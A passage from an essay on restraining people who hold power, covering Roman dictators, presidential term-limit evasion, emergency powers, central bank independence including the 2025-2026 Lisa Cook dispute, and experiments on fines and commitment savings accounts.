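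Some of the clearest evidence concerns the fairness of what the person threatening a fine asks for. In an experiment by Fehr and Rockenbach, an investor gave money to a trustee, asked for some back, and could threaten a fine if the trustee returned too little. The threat reduced repayments by 8% when the investor asked for an equal split of the gains, and by 38% when the investor asked for most of them. Trustees were most generous to investors who could have threatened a fine but chose not to.

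Players also react well to penalties from people who gain nothing by imposing them. In another game, group members could pay to punish those who contributed little to a common fund. The groups changed every round, so the punishers couldn't benefit later, yet contributions rose steadily. In a similar experiment, Bowles and his colleagues calculated that the punishments were too small to make contributing profitable, so he thinks the low contributors felt ashamed. This also supports outside checks, since an independent reviewer gains less from a penalty than a rival or an employer does.

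Taking part in making the rules also seems to help. Cardenas and colleagues ran a game in which Colombian villagers who depended on a forest could overuse a shared resource. In some groups, members could talk to each other, and they became more restrained. Other groups faced a small fine, and after a good start their behaviour became almost entirely selfish. This evidence is fairly good because the villagers faced the same problem in real life. But the experiment compared talking with a fine imposed from outside, so it didn't test whether a fine the villagers had agreed on themselves would have worked.

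The evidence that a moral explanation helps is weaker. Galbiati and Vertova found that a stated obligation to contribute to a common fund had more effect with a small incentive, and that a larger incentive added nothing. Outside the laboratory, Bowles's main example is Ireland, where plastic bag use fell by 94% within weeks of a small tax in 2002. The government had first run a publicity campaign about litter. But bringing your own bag is an easy way to avoid the tax, so the tax alone may explain much of the fall.

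Bowles also imagines a better notice for the Haifa centres. It would thank parents for being punctual, explain that lateness upsets children and keeps staff from their families, set a fine of 1,000 shekels, a hundred times the original, and let parents with a good excuse appeal to a committee. He guesses that this would have reduced lateness, but nobody has tried it. If it did work, the reason might be the larger fine rather than the explanation.

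The size of a penalty or payment also matters, though probably not in a simple way. In another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, students paid a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than students paid nothing per answer. A token penalty may similarly change how people see a duty without giving them much reason to perform it.

Finally, a check can't crowd out motives that people don't have. Gujarat's auditors were already reporting false readings on a large scale, so there was little honesty for the new system to undermine. The risk is greater in a young charity or a close-knit movement, where much of the good conduct may still be voluntary. Such a group could introduce outside checks before anyone is under suspicion and apply them to every leader. On Pettit's reasoning, this should cause less offence than singling someone out, although the evidence is mostly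 indirect.

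## Power lent for a limited time: Roman dictators and modern presidents

Pettit hoped to choose good people before resorting to penalties. According to Dai, one sign of a good person is giving up power after taking it for a supposedly temporary purpose, but few people ever get the chance to show this. The Romans gave about 70 men that chance by making them dictators for short periods to deal with emergencies. In his blog series *Collections*, the historian Bret Devereaux counts roughly 85 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC. No dictator seized control of the state or led a major revolt during any of them.

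Modern presidents have stepped down on time less reliably than Roman dictators did, even though modern constitutions usually state exactly when a president must leave. This suggests that whether leaders step down depends less on the written limit than on whether they could get away with staying.

### How the Romans appointed a dictator

After expelling their last king, the Romans divided power so that nobody could become king again. Every year they elected two consuls, who could veto each other's decisions. Lukas van den Berge explains in *Aims and Methods of Legal History* that these vetoes could also lead to deadlock, which was dangerous in a war. A dictator avoided this deadlock by taking charge of the whole response to a crisis.

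The Senate, an advisory council of former officials, usually recommended a dictatorship. One of the consuls then chose the dictator. He could pick anyone except himself, so a consul who wanted the job needed his colleague to appoint him. Most dictators were former consuls, but in 249 BC the Senate told the consul Claudius Pulcher to name a dictator because he had bungled a military command, and he was so angry that he chose his own former slave. The appointment was valid, but the man soon had to resign.

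Each dictator received a stated task, usually to fight a war, though some only held elections while the consuls were away with the army. In 216 BC, one dictator was appointed only to choose new senators, because so many had died fighting Hannibal at Cannae. Custom required a dictator to resign when he finished his task or after six months, whichever came first. Cincinnatus became a legend for resigning after 15 days in 458 BC, but Devereaux points out that other dictators also gave up their power, and that Cincinnatus was unusual only in how quickly he did it.

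### What a dictator could not do

A Roman dictator had more power than a consul but much less than the modern word suggests. Devereaux thinks the early dictators stepped down partly because they lacked the means to do anything else:

- The consuls and other officials kept their posts. They ranked below the dictator, but they would hardly have cooperated with one who announced that he was staying on.
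- A dictator couldn't make laws alone. He had to propose them to an assembly of citizens.
- His soldiers were citizens doing temporary service, and six months was too short to make them more loyal to him than to Rome.
- The tribunes, officials who protected the interests of ordinary people, remained outside his control and could obstruct him.

Historians disagree about whether tribunes could stop a dictator. Van den Berge writes that no other official could veto a dictator's decisions, but a story in Livy's *Ab urbe condita*, the main surviving history of the period, suggests that tribunes could stop one in practice. In 363 BC, during an epidemic, the Romans appointed Lucius Manlius dictator to hammer a nail into a temple, a ritual meant to appease the gods. Manlius wanted to command a war instead and began drafting soldiers. The tribunes united against him, and he resigned, "either voluntarily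 or through compulsion", Livy wrote. An ancient summary of Livy's work, *Livy, Periochae 6-10*, adds that a tribune took Manlius to court the next year for conducting the draft harshly, and that Manlius's son forced the tribune at sword-point to drop the case.

The details may be invented, since Manlius would have had little time to carry out a harsh draft. Key to Umbria, a history website, quotes the historian Mark Wilson as saying that Manlius would have held office for only a day or two to perform the ritual.

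### Why they stepped down

The traditional explanation is the six-month limit. The Byzantine historian Zonaras wrote that the Romans set the limit so that no dictator would get used to great power and start wanting to be king (Sententiae Antiquae, *Zonaras 7.13 Part IV*, 2016).

Marc de Wilde, a Dutch legal historian, doubts that the six-month limit was so important. In *The Dictator's Trust* (2012), he argues that moral and religious norms restrained dictators at least as much as formal rules did. Of the 94 dictators on record, he found six who seem to have stayed well beyond six months, and van den Berge notes that no surviving source describes this as controversial. Livy reports that after the Gauls sacked Rome, the Romans didn't let the dictator Camillus resign until a year had passed. De Wilde concludes that staying no longer than necessary was what mattered.

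He considers the most important norm to be *fides*, the duty to keep faith with people who have trusted you. The Romans worshipped Fides as a goddess, and Cicero called the virtue the foundation of justice. Breaking faith could also lead to prosecution, as it did in 150 BC for the Roman commander Galba after his conduct towards tribes in Iberia.

Other historians, including Vervaet (2018) in *The Date, Modalities and Legacy of Sulla's Abdication of His Dictatorship*, still accept the six-month limit, at least for dictators with a military task. Vervaet adds that the Senate or the people could extend it. He also describes an important weakness in the rule, which relied on the dictator to step down. A consul's term ended automatically after a year, but a dictator stayed in office until he formally resigned, even if he had finished his task or run out of time.

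Devereaux suggests a more selfish motive for resigning early. A dictator gained little by staying until the last day of such a short term. It was better for his career to solve the crisis quickly, resign, and return to politics with a reputation for public spirit. This would suit an unreliable altruist well, because it made giving up power a good deed that everyone could see.

A simple example shows how these explanations fit together. Suppose a dictator values stepping down honourably at 10 and ruling permanently at 100, and would lose 50 if he tried to seize power and failed. If his chance of success is *s*, trying is worth 100*s* − 50(1 − *s*), so he tries only if *s* is above 40%. If concern for his reputation or *fides* raises the value of stepping down to 40, *s* has to be above 60%. With newly drafted soldiers and a government full of rivals, his chance of success is probably far below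 either figure, so even a fairly selfish dictator would resign.

### How far to trust the record

Most of the evidence is late, and some of it is probably legend. Livy was born in 59 BC, more than four centuries after the first dictatorship, and he admitted that early records were "few and scanty" and that nearly all had burned with the city. He also wrote partly to give readers examples of good and bad character, so he had a reason to make dictators like Cincinnatus look better than they were. Easton's thesis on the dictatorship identifies a brief passage by Polybius as the oldest surviving analysis of the office, and even he wrote after the Romans had stopped using it.

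Historians' counts differ because the sources are so thin. Wilson counts 85 or more over three centuries in *Timeline of the Roman Dictatorship*, while van den Berge counts 88. A review of Wilson's *Dictator* (2022) reports that only one of 66 dictators tried to stay in office beyond his mandate. Wilson doubts that the six-month rule applied to anyone but the earliest dictators, partly because later ones sometimes stayed longer.

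Even if the record is accurate, the absence of takeovers is weaker evidence than it looks. If every dictatorship had carried a 1% risk of a takeover, the chance of seeing none in 85 would still have been about 43%. And a man appointed to run an election or hammer in a ritual nail had far less opportunity to seize power than one with an army. The later part of the record is probably more reliable, and it includes some of the hardest cases. Between 218 and 203 BC, while Hannibal was fighting in Italy, the Romans appointed at least 12 dictators, and all of them gave the power back.

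### Sulla and Caesar

After 202 BC the Romans appointed no dictator for about 120 years. Their wars had moved overseas, and they fought them by extending the commands of ordinary generals and governors. These commands looked less alarming than the dictatorship, a powerful office held for only months, but they lasted much longer. Far from Rome, a commander had no colleague who could veto his decisions, and he could keep the same army for years. Gaius Marius held military commands continuously from 107 to 100 BC.

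The general Lucius Cornelius Sulla showed how dangerous this was. When the government took away his command in 88 BC, he marched his army on Rome. He did it again in 83, after his soldiers had followed him for more than five years. Once he had captured the city and begun killing his opponents, a frightened assembly made him dictator by law "for reforming the constitution", a task no dictator had ever had. The law set no time limit on his dictatorship. He could make laws alone and expel senators, and the tribunes could no longer obstruct him.

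It's easy to see when a war or an election is over, but only Sulla could decide when he had finished reforming the constitution. Yet he resigned sometime between 81 and 79 BC. The ancient historian Appian was amazed that he gave up so much power voluntarily. Vervaet thinks Sulla always meant to resign, because his task implied that he would step down once he had completed it.

Sulla therefore passed one of Dai's tests, which is a good reason not to rely on that test alone. He gave up power only after killing thousands of people and changing the constitution to favor his own side. Giving it up then was much less of a sacrifice because few of his enemies were left to use it against him.

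Julius Caesar took power in the same way. He commanded an army in Gaul from 58 to 50 BC, turned it against the government in 49, and became dictator through a law like Sulla's. His dictatorship was renewed until February 44 BC, when he became dictator *perpetuo*, usually translated as "for life". Wilson suggests that it may have meant only "without interruption", so that Caesar could still resign when he chose and his position would have been similar to Sulla's. A group of senators killed him the next month, before it was clear whether he would resign. Mark Antony then had the office abolished, but this didn't save the Republic, because Caesar's heir Augustus found other ways to rule alone.

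Devereaux points out that Sulla and Caesar both marched on Rome before they became dictators, so he blames the loss of the safeguards around the office more than the office itself. In the numerical example, a loyal army that has already captured the capital raises *s* well above 60%, and honour and career prospects are then not enough to stop a man who wants to rule.

This also makes de Wilde's argument about trust less reassuring. In *Just Trust Us* (2015), he compares the fall of the Roman Republic with the decline of the Weimar Republic in Germany, where emergency powers also became an ordinary way of governing. He finds that public trust can restrain a leader when the law doesn't, but can also make people accept a leader who breaks the law.

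### Presidents who reach their last term

Most elected presidents now face a clearer limit than the Roman dictators did, usually one or two terms of four to seven years. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), Versteeg, Horley and colleagues studied 234 cases in 106 countries in which a president's last permitted term was due to end between 2000 and August 2018, and found 60 attempts to get round the limit. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their last term tried to stay, or about half outside the strongest democracies.

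Two-thirds of the attempts succeeded. In 46 of the 60 attempts, the leader had first come to office through a democratic election, so few were soldiers who had seized power. The leaders used five methods that were at least arguably legal, and none simply ignored the constitution.

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution to extend or remove the limit | 40 | 25 |
| Ask the courts to interpret the limit away | 6 | 5 |
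| Install a loyal successor and keep control from behind the scenes | 6 | 2 |
| Adopt a new constitution and start counting terms again | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

Constitutions are usually harder to change than ordinary laws, but a president who controls the institutions that have to agree can still change them. Rwanda's constitution required the approval of three-quarters of each chamber of parliament and a referendum to change the presidential term. Supporters of President Paul Kagame collected 3.6 million signatures for a change, in a country with about six million voters. Parliament approved it, more than 98% of voters agreed, and Kagame can now stay in office until 2034.

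As part of the settlement of Tajikistan's civil war, the two sides agreed to limit presidents to one seven-year term, so that the Islamist opposition would have a chance of winning the office. In 2003 President Emomali Rahmon held a referendum that allowed two terms and didn't count the one he was already serving. Another referendum in 2016 abolished the limit.

The least successful method was to install a loyal successor. Four of the six presidents who tried it failed, though Vladimir Putin succeeded with Dmitry Medvedev. One likely reason for the failures is that a successor can refuse to give the power back.

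Courts rarely helped enforce term limits. Only Colombia's Constitutional Court succeeded in stopping a president, when it blocked Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010. Niger's court tried to stop its president and failed. Courts more often sided with the president, and they played some part in 30% of the successful attempts to get around the limits. In Bolivia, for example, Evo Morales filled the highest court with sympathetic judges, who reinterpreted the limit.

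Public resistance worked better. It defeated 12 of the 15 attempted amendments that failed. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the parliament buildings. In Zambia, President Frederick Chiluba's supporters spent months harassing opponents of a third term, but he withdrew his support for the amendment the day before it was due in parliament because he realised it might lose.

These results probably understate what courts can do, because presidents are more likely to try to stay past the limit when they expect to win. If everyone knows that a country's judges will enforce the limit, a president may never test them, and the data won't show the judges' effect. For the same reason, we can't tell how many of the presidents who left on time did so because of the limit and how many wanted to retire anyway. But the evidence suggests that once a president has decided that staying is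 possible, a court is unlikely to stop them.

### Promises and old constitutions

Promises made before taking office are even weaker evidence. Elkins (2021), in *Term-limit evasions and the non-compliance cycle*, describes Gerardo Machado, who ran for president of Cuba in 1924 on a firm promise to serve only one term. In July 1927 he told colleagues that accepting re-election would dishonour him after he had opposed it for 25 years and fought in two revolutions over it. The next year he won a second term, of six years instead of four, but opponents angry that he had stayed on forced him out early, in 1933. Simón Bolívar also insisted on term limits until he was in power, and then argued that Bolivia's president should serve for life.

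Elkins calls this apparent hypocrisy, "or at least cognitive dissonance". Machado may well have been sincere in 1924 and changed only once he had power, as in Dai's master-slave model. The same could happen to founders who promise to limit their own control of a company.

Almost every Latin American constitution since the early nineteenth century has limited the president's time in office. Yet Elkins found that presidents in nearly every country have at some point stayed longer than the constitution allowed when they first took office. He thinks each violation makes the next one more likely. A president who can't change the limit may replace the whole constitution, and people have had no time to come to respect the new one. Brazil's 1934 constitution was only three years old when President Getúlio Vargas declared it void, and few people defended it. Venezuela has had 24 constitutions since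 independence, and Hugo Chávez replaced the one in force in 1999 partly to extend his term.

Mexico is the main exception. Its 1917 constitution allows a president only one term, and nobody has successfully broken that rule. Elkins attributes this largely to Mexicans' respect for the document. It's hard to be sure which came first, because constitutions also last longer where presidents obey them. Still, his argument gives a reason to resist the first evasion of a term limit even when the president is good at the job, since a worse president can later use the same method.

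### How a clear limit helps people resist

China's government routinely violates the constitution's guarantee of free speech without amending it. But it did amend the constitution to let Xi Jinping serve more than ten years as president, and 2,958 of 2,964 legislators voted for the change. Versteeg and colleagues think the difference is that the free speech guarantee is vague, whereas everybody can see that a third term violates a two-term limit.

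The political scientist Barry Weingast showed in 1997 why it matters that everybody sees the same thing. A ruler can usually defeat one group of opponents but not all at once, so each group has to guess what the others will do. A small game based on his model has two groups, A and B. Each group gains 3 if a president who has overstayed is removed and loses 2 if it protests, and the protest succeeds only if both groups join.

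| | B protests | B stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| **A protests** | A gets +1, B gets +1 | A gets −2, B gets 0 |
| **A stays at home** | A gets 0, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If *q* is the chance that B will protest, protesting is worth 3*q* − 2 to A. So A protests only if *q* is more than two-thirds.

Suppose the constitution said only that a president must not stay "too long". A thinks the president has done so, but believes there is just a 50% chance that B agrees. A then stays at home, even if it is sure that B would protest if B agreed. With a two-term limit, both groups know when a president has broken the rule, and each knows that the other knows. If they have also come to expect protests against a third term, *q* can be close to 1.

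A clear limit doesn't guarantee this. If each group expects the other to stay at home, both will, however obvious the violation is. They need a signal that it is time to act, and an attempt to change the constitution can provide one because it is public and often requires a referendum. This may help explain why amendments failed more often than requests to a court, although six court cases are too few for a reliable comparison.

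The president can also try to divide the opposition. In this game, any reward worth more than 1 is enough to keep B at home, and A can't win alone. Weingast was particularly interested in this danger. A broad opposition is harder to buy off, and according to Versteeg and colleagues, resistance was most effective in practice when it brought together a wide range of people, such as students, trade unions, businesses and clergy.

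The game treats each group as a single person, which makes resistance look easier than it is. A student in a large crowd can leave the protest to others, just as Indonesian villagers left it to others to complain about stolen gravel. But presidents can also be wrong about how much support they have. People under an authoritarian government often hide their real opinions, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. When a few people protest, others discover that they aren't alone, and a small demonstration can grow quickly. This is one reason even careful presidents sometimes attempt an amendment and lose.

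The Romans may not have needed such a precise date. If de Wilde and Wilson are right, people expected a dictator to leave when his task was done, and everyone could see whether the enemy had left. The senators also knew each other and could easily agree that someone had stayed too long. In a country of millions, where people disagree about whether the president is still needed, a written date is much safer.

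### States of emergency

The closest modern equivalent of the Roman dictatorship is a state of emergency, in which a government temporarily gains extra powers. About nine in ten modern constitutions provide for one. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, in *Autocratization by Decree*, examined sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so a 4% risk in an ordinary year, for example, would become 7% under an emergency.

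The emergency powers may not have caused all of this increase. Governments declare emergencies during wars, uprisings and economic crises, which can damage democracy by themselves. Leaders who already intend to weaken the courts or parliament may also be more likely to declare an emergency. The best test would compare countries that faced similar crises with and without emergency powers, but such pairs are hard to find. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a leader will use these powers only for the purpose that justified them.

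In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) classified 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful, or about 13%. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to violate the constitution. The other 738 declarations may still have done harm, since most presidents who overstay their terms find a legal way to do it.

They also found that declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional in countries where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This could happen even if outside checks help, because every extra requirement is one more that a government can violate, so the same conduct may be unlawful in one country and lawful in another. A government that expects to lose the vote also has a reason to skip it. Even then the requirement can be useful, because opponents can point to the missing vote as a clear violation.

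The United States shows what can happen when the requirements are weak. The New Republic's *How Trump's "Emergency" Powers Could Become Permanent* reports that Donald Trump declared eight national emergencies within a few months of returning to office in 2025, and used emergency powers to send the military to the southern border and impose worldwide tariffs. George W. Bush declared 14 during his presidency, all aimed at specific foreign groups or governments. The magazine is critical of Trump, but the article notes that Joe Biden was also accused of stretching emergency powers when he tried to cancel student debt.

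Under American law, each of these emergencies ends after a year unless the president renews it, so the power lapses automatically, like a consul's but unlike a dictator's. But the same person declares the emergency, receives the extra powers, and decides whether to keep them for another year. A Roman consul could declare that the city needed a dictator, but he had to give the job to somebody else.

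## Central banks as a commitment against one's own later wishes

An American president can renew their own emergency powers every year, but can't order the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, to cut interest rates. Most rich countries leave interest rates to officials whom the government can't easily dismiss. One reason is that politicians want cheap loans and plenty of jobs before an election and worry less about the inflation that may follow. Economists give a less obvious reason, which would apply even if every politician were perfectly altruistic.

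Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the best policy to announce may no longer be the best one to carry out once people have relied on it. Economists call this time inconsistency. One of their examples is a government that doesn't want houses on a flood plain. Suppose 100 families would each gain 1 by building there instead of somewhere safer, floods would cost each of them 4, and a levee protecting them all would cost 150. If the families believe the government will never build the levee, they stay away. But once the houses are there, spending 150 prevents losses of 400, so a government that cares about the families builds it. The families can foresee this, so they move in, and the country spends 150 to gain 100.

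Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented a drug, patients do best if anyone may copy it, but fewer people would try to invent drugs if they expected copying to be allowed.

The problem arises because nothing makes later policymakers take into account how people's expectations of them affect decisions today. Kydland and Prescott point out that shortsightedness isn't the cause, since the policymakers in their model consider the whole future. Stokey (2003) notes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, without a greedy despot or conflicting goals.

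Dai's unreliable altruists may lose their good motives after gaining power, whereas in the flood plain example the motives stay the same and only the situation changes. Precommitment can help in both cases, just as registering a trial in advance can help in medicine.

### Why a well-meaning central bank creates inflation

Kydland and Prescott's main example was inflation, which Robert Barro and David Gordon turned into a simple model in 1983. Workers agree their wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than that, labour becomes cheaper for firms, which hire more people. Inflation is harmful in itself, but unexpected inflation creates jobs. The model describes society's loss as

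½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation in per cent, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and b is the value of the jobs that one point of unexpected inflation creates. Suppose b is 4. When the central bank sets inflation, people have already formed their expectations. If inflation is 3%, raising it slightly adds harm at a rate of 3 per point and brings benefits at a rate of 4, so the bank raises it. It stops only at 4%, where the two rates are equal.

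| What happens | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank makes a binding promise of zero | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| The bank promises zero, people believe it, and it breaks the promise | 0% | 4% | −8 |
| The bank is free to choose, and people know it | 4% | 4% | 8 |
| People expect 4%, but the bank delivers zero | 4% | 0% | 16 |

The bank gains 8 by breaking a promise that people believe, so people won't believe a promise it is free to break. They expect 4% inflation, the bank delivers it, and nobody gets an extra job. As the last row shows, the bank can't escape by delivering zero inflation for a year. If people still expect 4%, labour becomes too expensive and firms dismiss workers, which is worse than the inflation.

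Reputation can partly replace a binding promise. In one version of the model, people who have been deceived expect high inflation for a year and then trust the bank again. If the bank values next year's losses at a fraction *q* of this year's, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is b(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*). With b = 4, that is about 0.2% if the bank is patient (*q* = 0.9) and 1.3% if *q* = 0.5. A finance minister who expects to lose an election next month has a *q* near zero, so people will expect inflation of nearly 4%.

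Alan Blinder, an economist who was vice chair of the Federal Reserve in the 1990s, doubted that this describes real central banks. He said he had never noticed colleagues wanting to surprise the public with inflation, and that they didn't try to push unemployment below the level the economy could sustain, which in the model means that b is zero. If he was right, politicians' impatience is a better argument for independent central banks than time inconsistency.

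### Three ways to make the promise binding

An independent central bank gives decisions on interest rates to people with longer horizons. The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so if nobody leaves early, a president fills one seat every two years and can't choose a majority within a four-year term. The governors also share these decisions with representatives of 12 regional banks, and Congress doesn't control their budget. But in the model, independence alone doesn't solve the problem, because an independent governor who shares society's preferences faces the same temptation as anyone else.

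For this reason, Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that a government should appoint a governor who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the governor gives inflation four times the normal weight, they choose 1% instead of 4%, and society's loss falls from 8 to 0.5. This commitment lasts only while the governor is in office, and the government chooses the successor. Such a governor would also do less to help people during a recession.

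The third device is a public target with a penalty for missing it. Carl Walsh showed in 1995 that a simple penalty could remove the temptation completely. If the governor loses *t* for each point of inflation, they choose inflation of b − *t*, so in the example a penalty of 4 per point brings it to zero. New Zealand had already tried something similar with a 1989 law that made stable prices the central bank's main goal. The governor and the finance minister publicly agreed a target, at first 0% to 2%, and the governor could lose the job for missing it. The government could override the target, but only openly and for a limited time.

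Inflation in New Zealand fell from over 10% in the mid-1980s to around 2% in the early 1990s. Much of the fall came before the law took effect, and inflation was also falling in most rich countries. When inflation rose above the target in 1995, the governor, Don Brash, kept his job. A penalty that a government never imposes may still deter, but later governors probably learned from this that they could miss the target slightly and keep their jobs.

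All three devices depend on laws that legislators can change. A later New Zealand government added employment to the bank's goals, and the next one removed it. It also matters whether a commitment lasts if legislators do nothing. The Second Bank of the United States, an early central bank, would lose its charter unless Congress extended it. President Andrew Jackson, who called the bank a "hydra of corruption", vetoed the extension in 1832, and the country had no central bank for about 80 years. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court partly blamed Jackson's campaign for the financial panics that followed. Congress gave the Federal Reserve only a 20-year charter in 1913 but made it permanent in 1927, so a hostile president now has to get a law passed to end it, instead of just blocking one. A commitment is safer if it continues until repealed, unlike emergency powers, which are safer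 if they expire unless renewed.

### Do independent central banks keep inflation low?

In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries over the period 1955 to 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation. It averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, whose central banks were the most independent, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, whose central banks were among the least. Growth and unemployment showed no clear relationship with independence. The model predicts this, since only unexpected inflation creates jobs and people soon learn what to expect.

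Sixteen countries are too few to settle the question, and Ana Carolina Garriga has since recorded central bank laws in 182. In 2020, she and Cesar Rodriguez found that greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in up to 118 developing countries, and that the link was stronger in more democratic ones. Earlier research on developing countries had found that legal independence predicted little about inflation, but that inflation was higher where governors lost their jobs often. A legal guarantee probably means less where a government can make a governor resign just by asking.

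Public dislike of inflation may also explain both low inflation and independent central banks. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and they might have voted out any government that let prices soar, whatever the law said about the central bank. Adam Posen made a related argument in 1993 about banks and other financial firms, which often dislike inflation and lobby for a central bank that will fight it. If opposition to inflation is what keeps it low, a country that copied Germany's law without sharing German attitudes would gain little.

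Britain provides a partial test. In May 1997 a new government unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates, and the inflation implied by government bond prices fell at once. Public attitudes can't have changed overnight, so investors must have thought the new arrangement mattered. But bond prices show only what investors expected, and investors may also have taken the decision as a sign that the new government was serious about inflation.

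Bennett McCallum raised a more basic objection in 1995. A government that would break a promise about inflation could also break its promise to leave the central bank alone or to punish the governor for missing the target. Delegation would then only move the commitment problem from the bank to the government. This is true, but moving the problem can still help if the second promise is harder to break. Cutting interest rates takes one meeting, while changing a central bank law usually takes months of public debate and the votes of people who may oppose it.

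### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

American law lets the president dismiss a Federal Reserve governor only "for cause", but a president who can't change that law can try to use the exception. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the bank's first 111 years. On 20 August 2025 the head of the federal housing agency publicly accused the governor Lisa Cook of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the board. Less than half an hour later, President Donald Trump, who had long demanded large cuts in interest rates, called for her resignation. On 25 August he announced that he had fired her, although her term ran until 2038. Cook denied the charge and sued.

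Lower courts let her keep working during the case, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed, five to four. Trump's lawyers argued that courts could not review his reasons. The majority answered that this would in effect let him dismiss governors at will. It reasoned that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext, governors would think about that when they voted. It ruled that before a president can dismiss a governor, the governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to respond.

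The ruling didn't settle whether the accusation against Cook, if true, would justify removing her. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that the court struck down similar protections at another agency the same day, leaving the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far to a general rule that presidents may dismiss senior officials at will. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions.

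Prosecutors also opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve. In March 2026 a federal judge called it part of an improper campaign to force rate cuts, and the government dropped it in April (Michigan Public, *Justice Department drops probe into Fed Chair Jerome Powell*, 2026). Thom Tillis, a senator from Trump's party, had refused to support Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice to succeed Powell, until the investigation ended. Powell could also deny Trump a vacancy by staying on the board, because his separate term as a governor runs until January 2028 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In late October Trump was still calling for him to leave.

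Warsh took over in May. Trump said he was confident Warsh would lower rates and that he wouldn't have chosen him otherwise, although Warsh told senators he had never promised a cut. CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026) reported that the bank instead raised rates in September, for the first time in three years. Reuters' *Warsh says politics played no role in Fed's rate decision* (2026) attributes Warsh's tough position partly to persistent inflation and partly to investors' doubts about his independence. He seems to have had to show that he wasn't doing what the president wanted. In October the bank left rates at 3.75% to 4%, and Cook was one of two members who voted for another rise.

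But independence had not kept inflation low. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Warsh acknowledged that inflation had exceeded the bank's 2% goal for close to six years.

The Supreme Court had left Trump free to try again with a proper procedure. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reported that he set up a committee in October to investigate Cook. Its three members are his chief economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary, and the head of another agency, whom he appointed. The committee therefore isn't an outside check, though courts can still review what he does with its advice. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported that on 17 November Cook refused to attend a hearing planned for December. Her lawyer called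 the committee a façade for a decision already made, and the administration said it might count her absence against her.

The commitment has held so far, though narrowly, and interest rates have moved the opposite way from what the president wanted. Cook kept her seat by one vote on the Supreme Court, and a single senator helped end the investigation of Powell. Formal protection also doesn't help if a governor gives in to pressure. White House tapes record Richard Nixon pressing Arthur Burns, then chair of the Federal Reserve, for easier money before the 1972 election. Nixon could do this without firing anyone, though economists still argue about how much it influenced Burns.

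### Binding oneself and binding others

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster used the story of Ulysses to explain precommitment. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them not to release him however much he begged. Elster compared him to a society that adopts a constitution to protect itself from its later passions.

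Elster corrected the comparison with Ulysses in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). Ulysses bound only himself, but people who write constitutions mostly bind others, such as political opponents and later generations. Elster credited the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip with the criticism that in politics people try to bind others and never themselves.

The Federal Reserve fits the later view better. The legislators who last reorganised it, in 1935, have long since left Congress, and their law now restrains a president who never agreed to it. The Supreme Court, by contrast, describes the Congress of the 1780s as having had "to tie its own hands" when it gave up the power to create money. Limits on a president's term also restrain people who did not set them, although *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limit* calls them precommitments by the whole political community.

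This weakens one argument for obeying such rules. Ulysses' crew could ignore his pleas because he had told them to, but a president can fairly reply that he never asked to be bound, and that voters elected him more recently than the legislators who made the rule. Defenders of the rule then have to argue that it still benefits the public. On the other hand, people don't need much virtue to make a rule that binds others. Legislators may restrain a future president simply because they expect to dislike him.

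### How many people tie themselves up

Most people decline when offered a commitment that binds only themselves. In a trial published in 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. They offered 710 randomly chosen current or former customers an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or savings target that the customer had set. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so its only advantage was the restriction.

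Only 202 people, or 28%, accepted. Women who were more impatient about money today than about money in the future were especially likely to accept, which suggests that they recognised this weakness in themselves. After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in a comparison group that wasn't offered it. This average includes the 72% who declined, so the effect on those who accepted must have been much larger. But about half of those who opened an account made no deposits after the first, so a minority of customers did most of the extra saving.

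The account may have constrained other people as well as the saver. In later work, the same economists found that it gave women more say in household decisions. A woman who can't withdraw her savings has a good reason to refuse a relative who asks for them.

The 28% acceptance rate suggests that institutions should not wait for leaders to volunteer. The customers had good reason to save, and the account protected them from a fairly harmless temptation. A founder who gives up the power to dismiss the board loses far more. People who accept may also differ from those who refuse, because they know they might weaken and care about it. Accepting a burdensome restriction is therefore some evidence of good character, but we can't use it to judge the much larger group that nobody has asked.

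### When circumstances change

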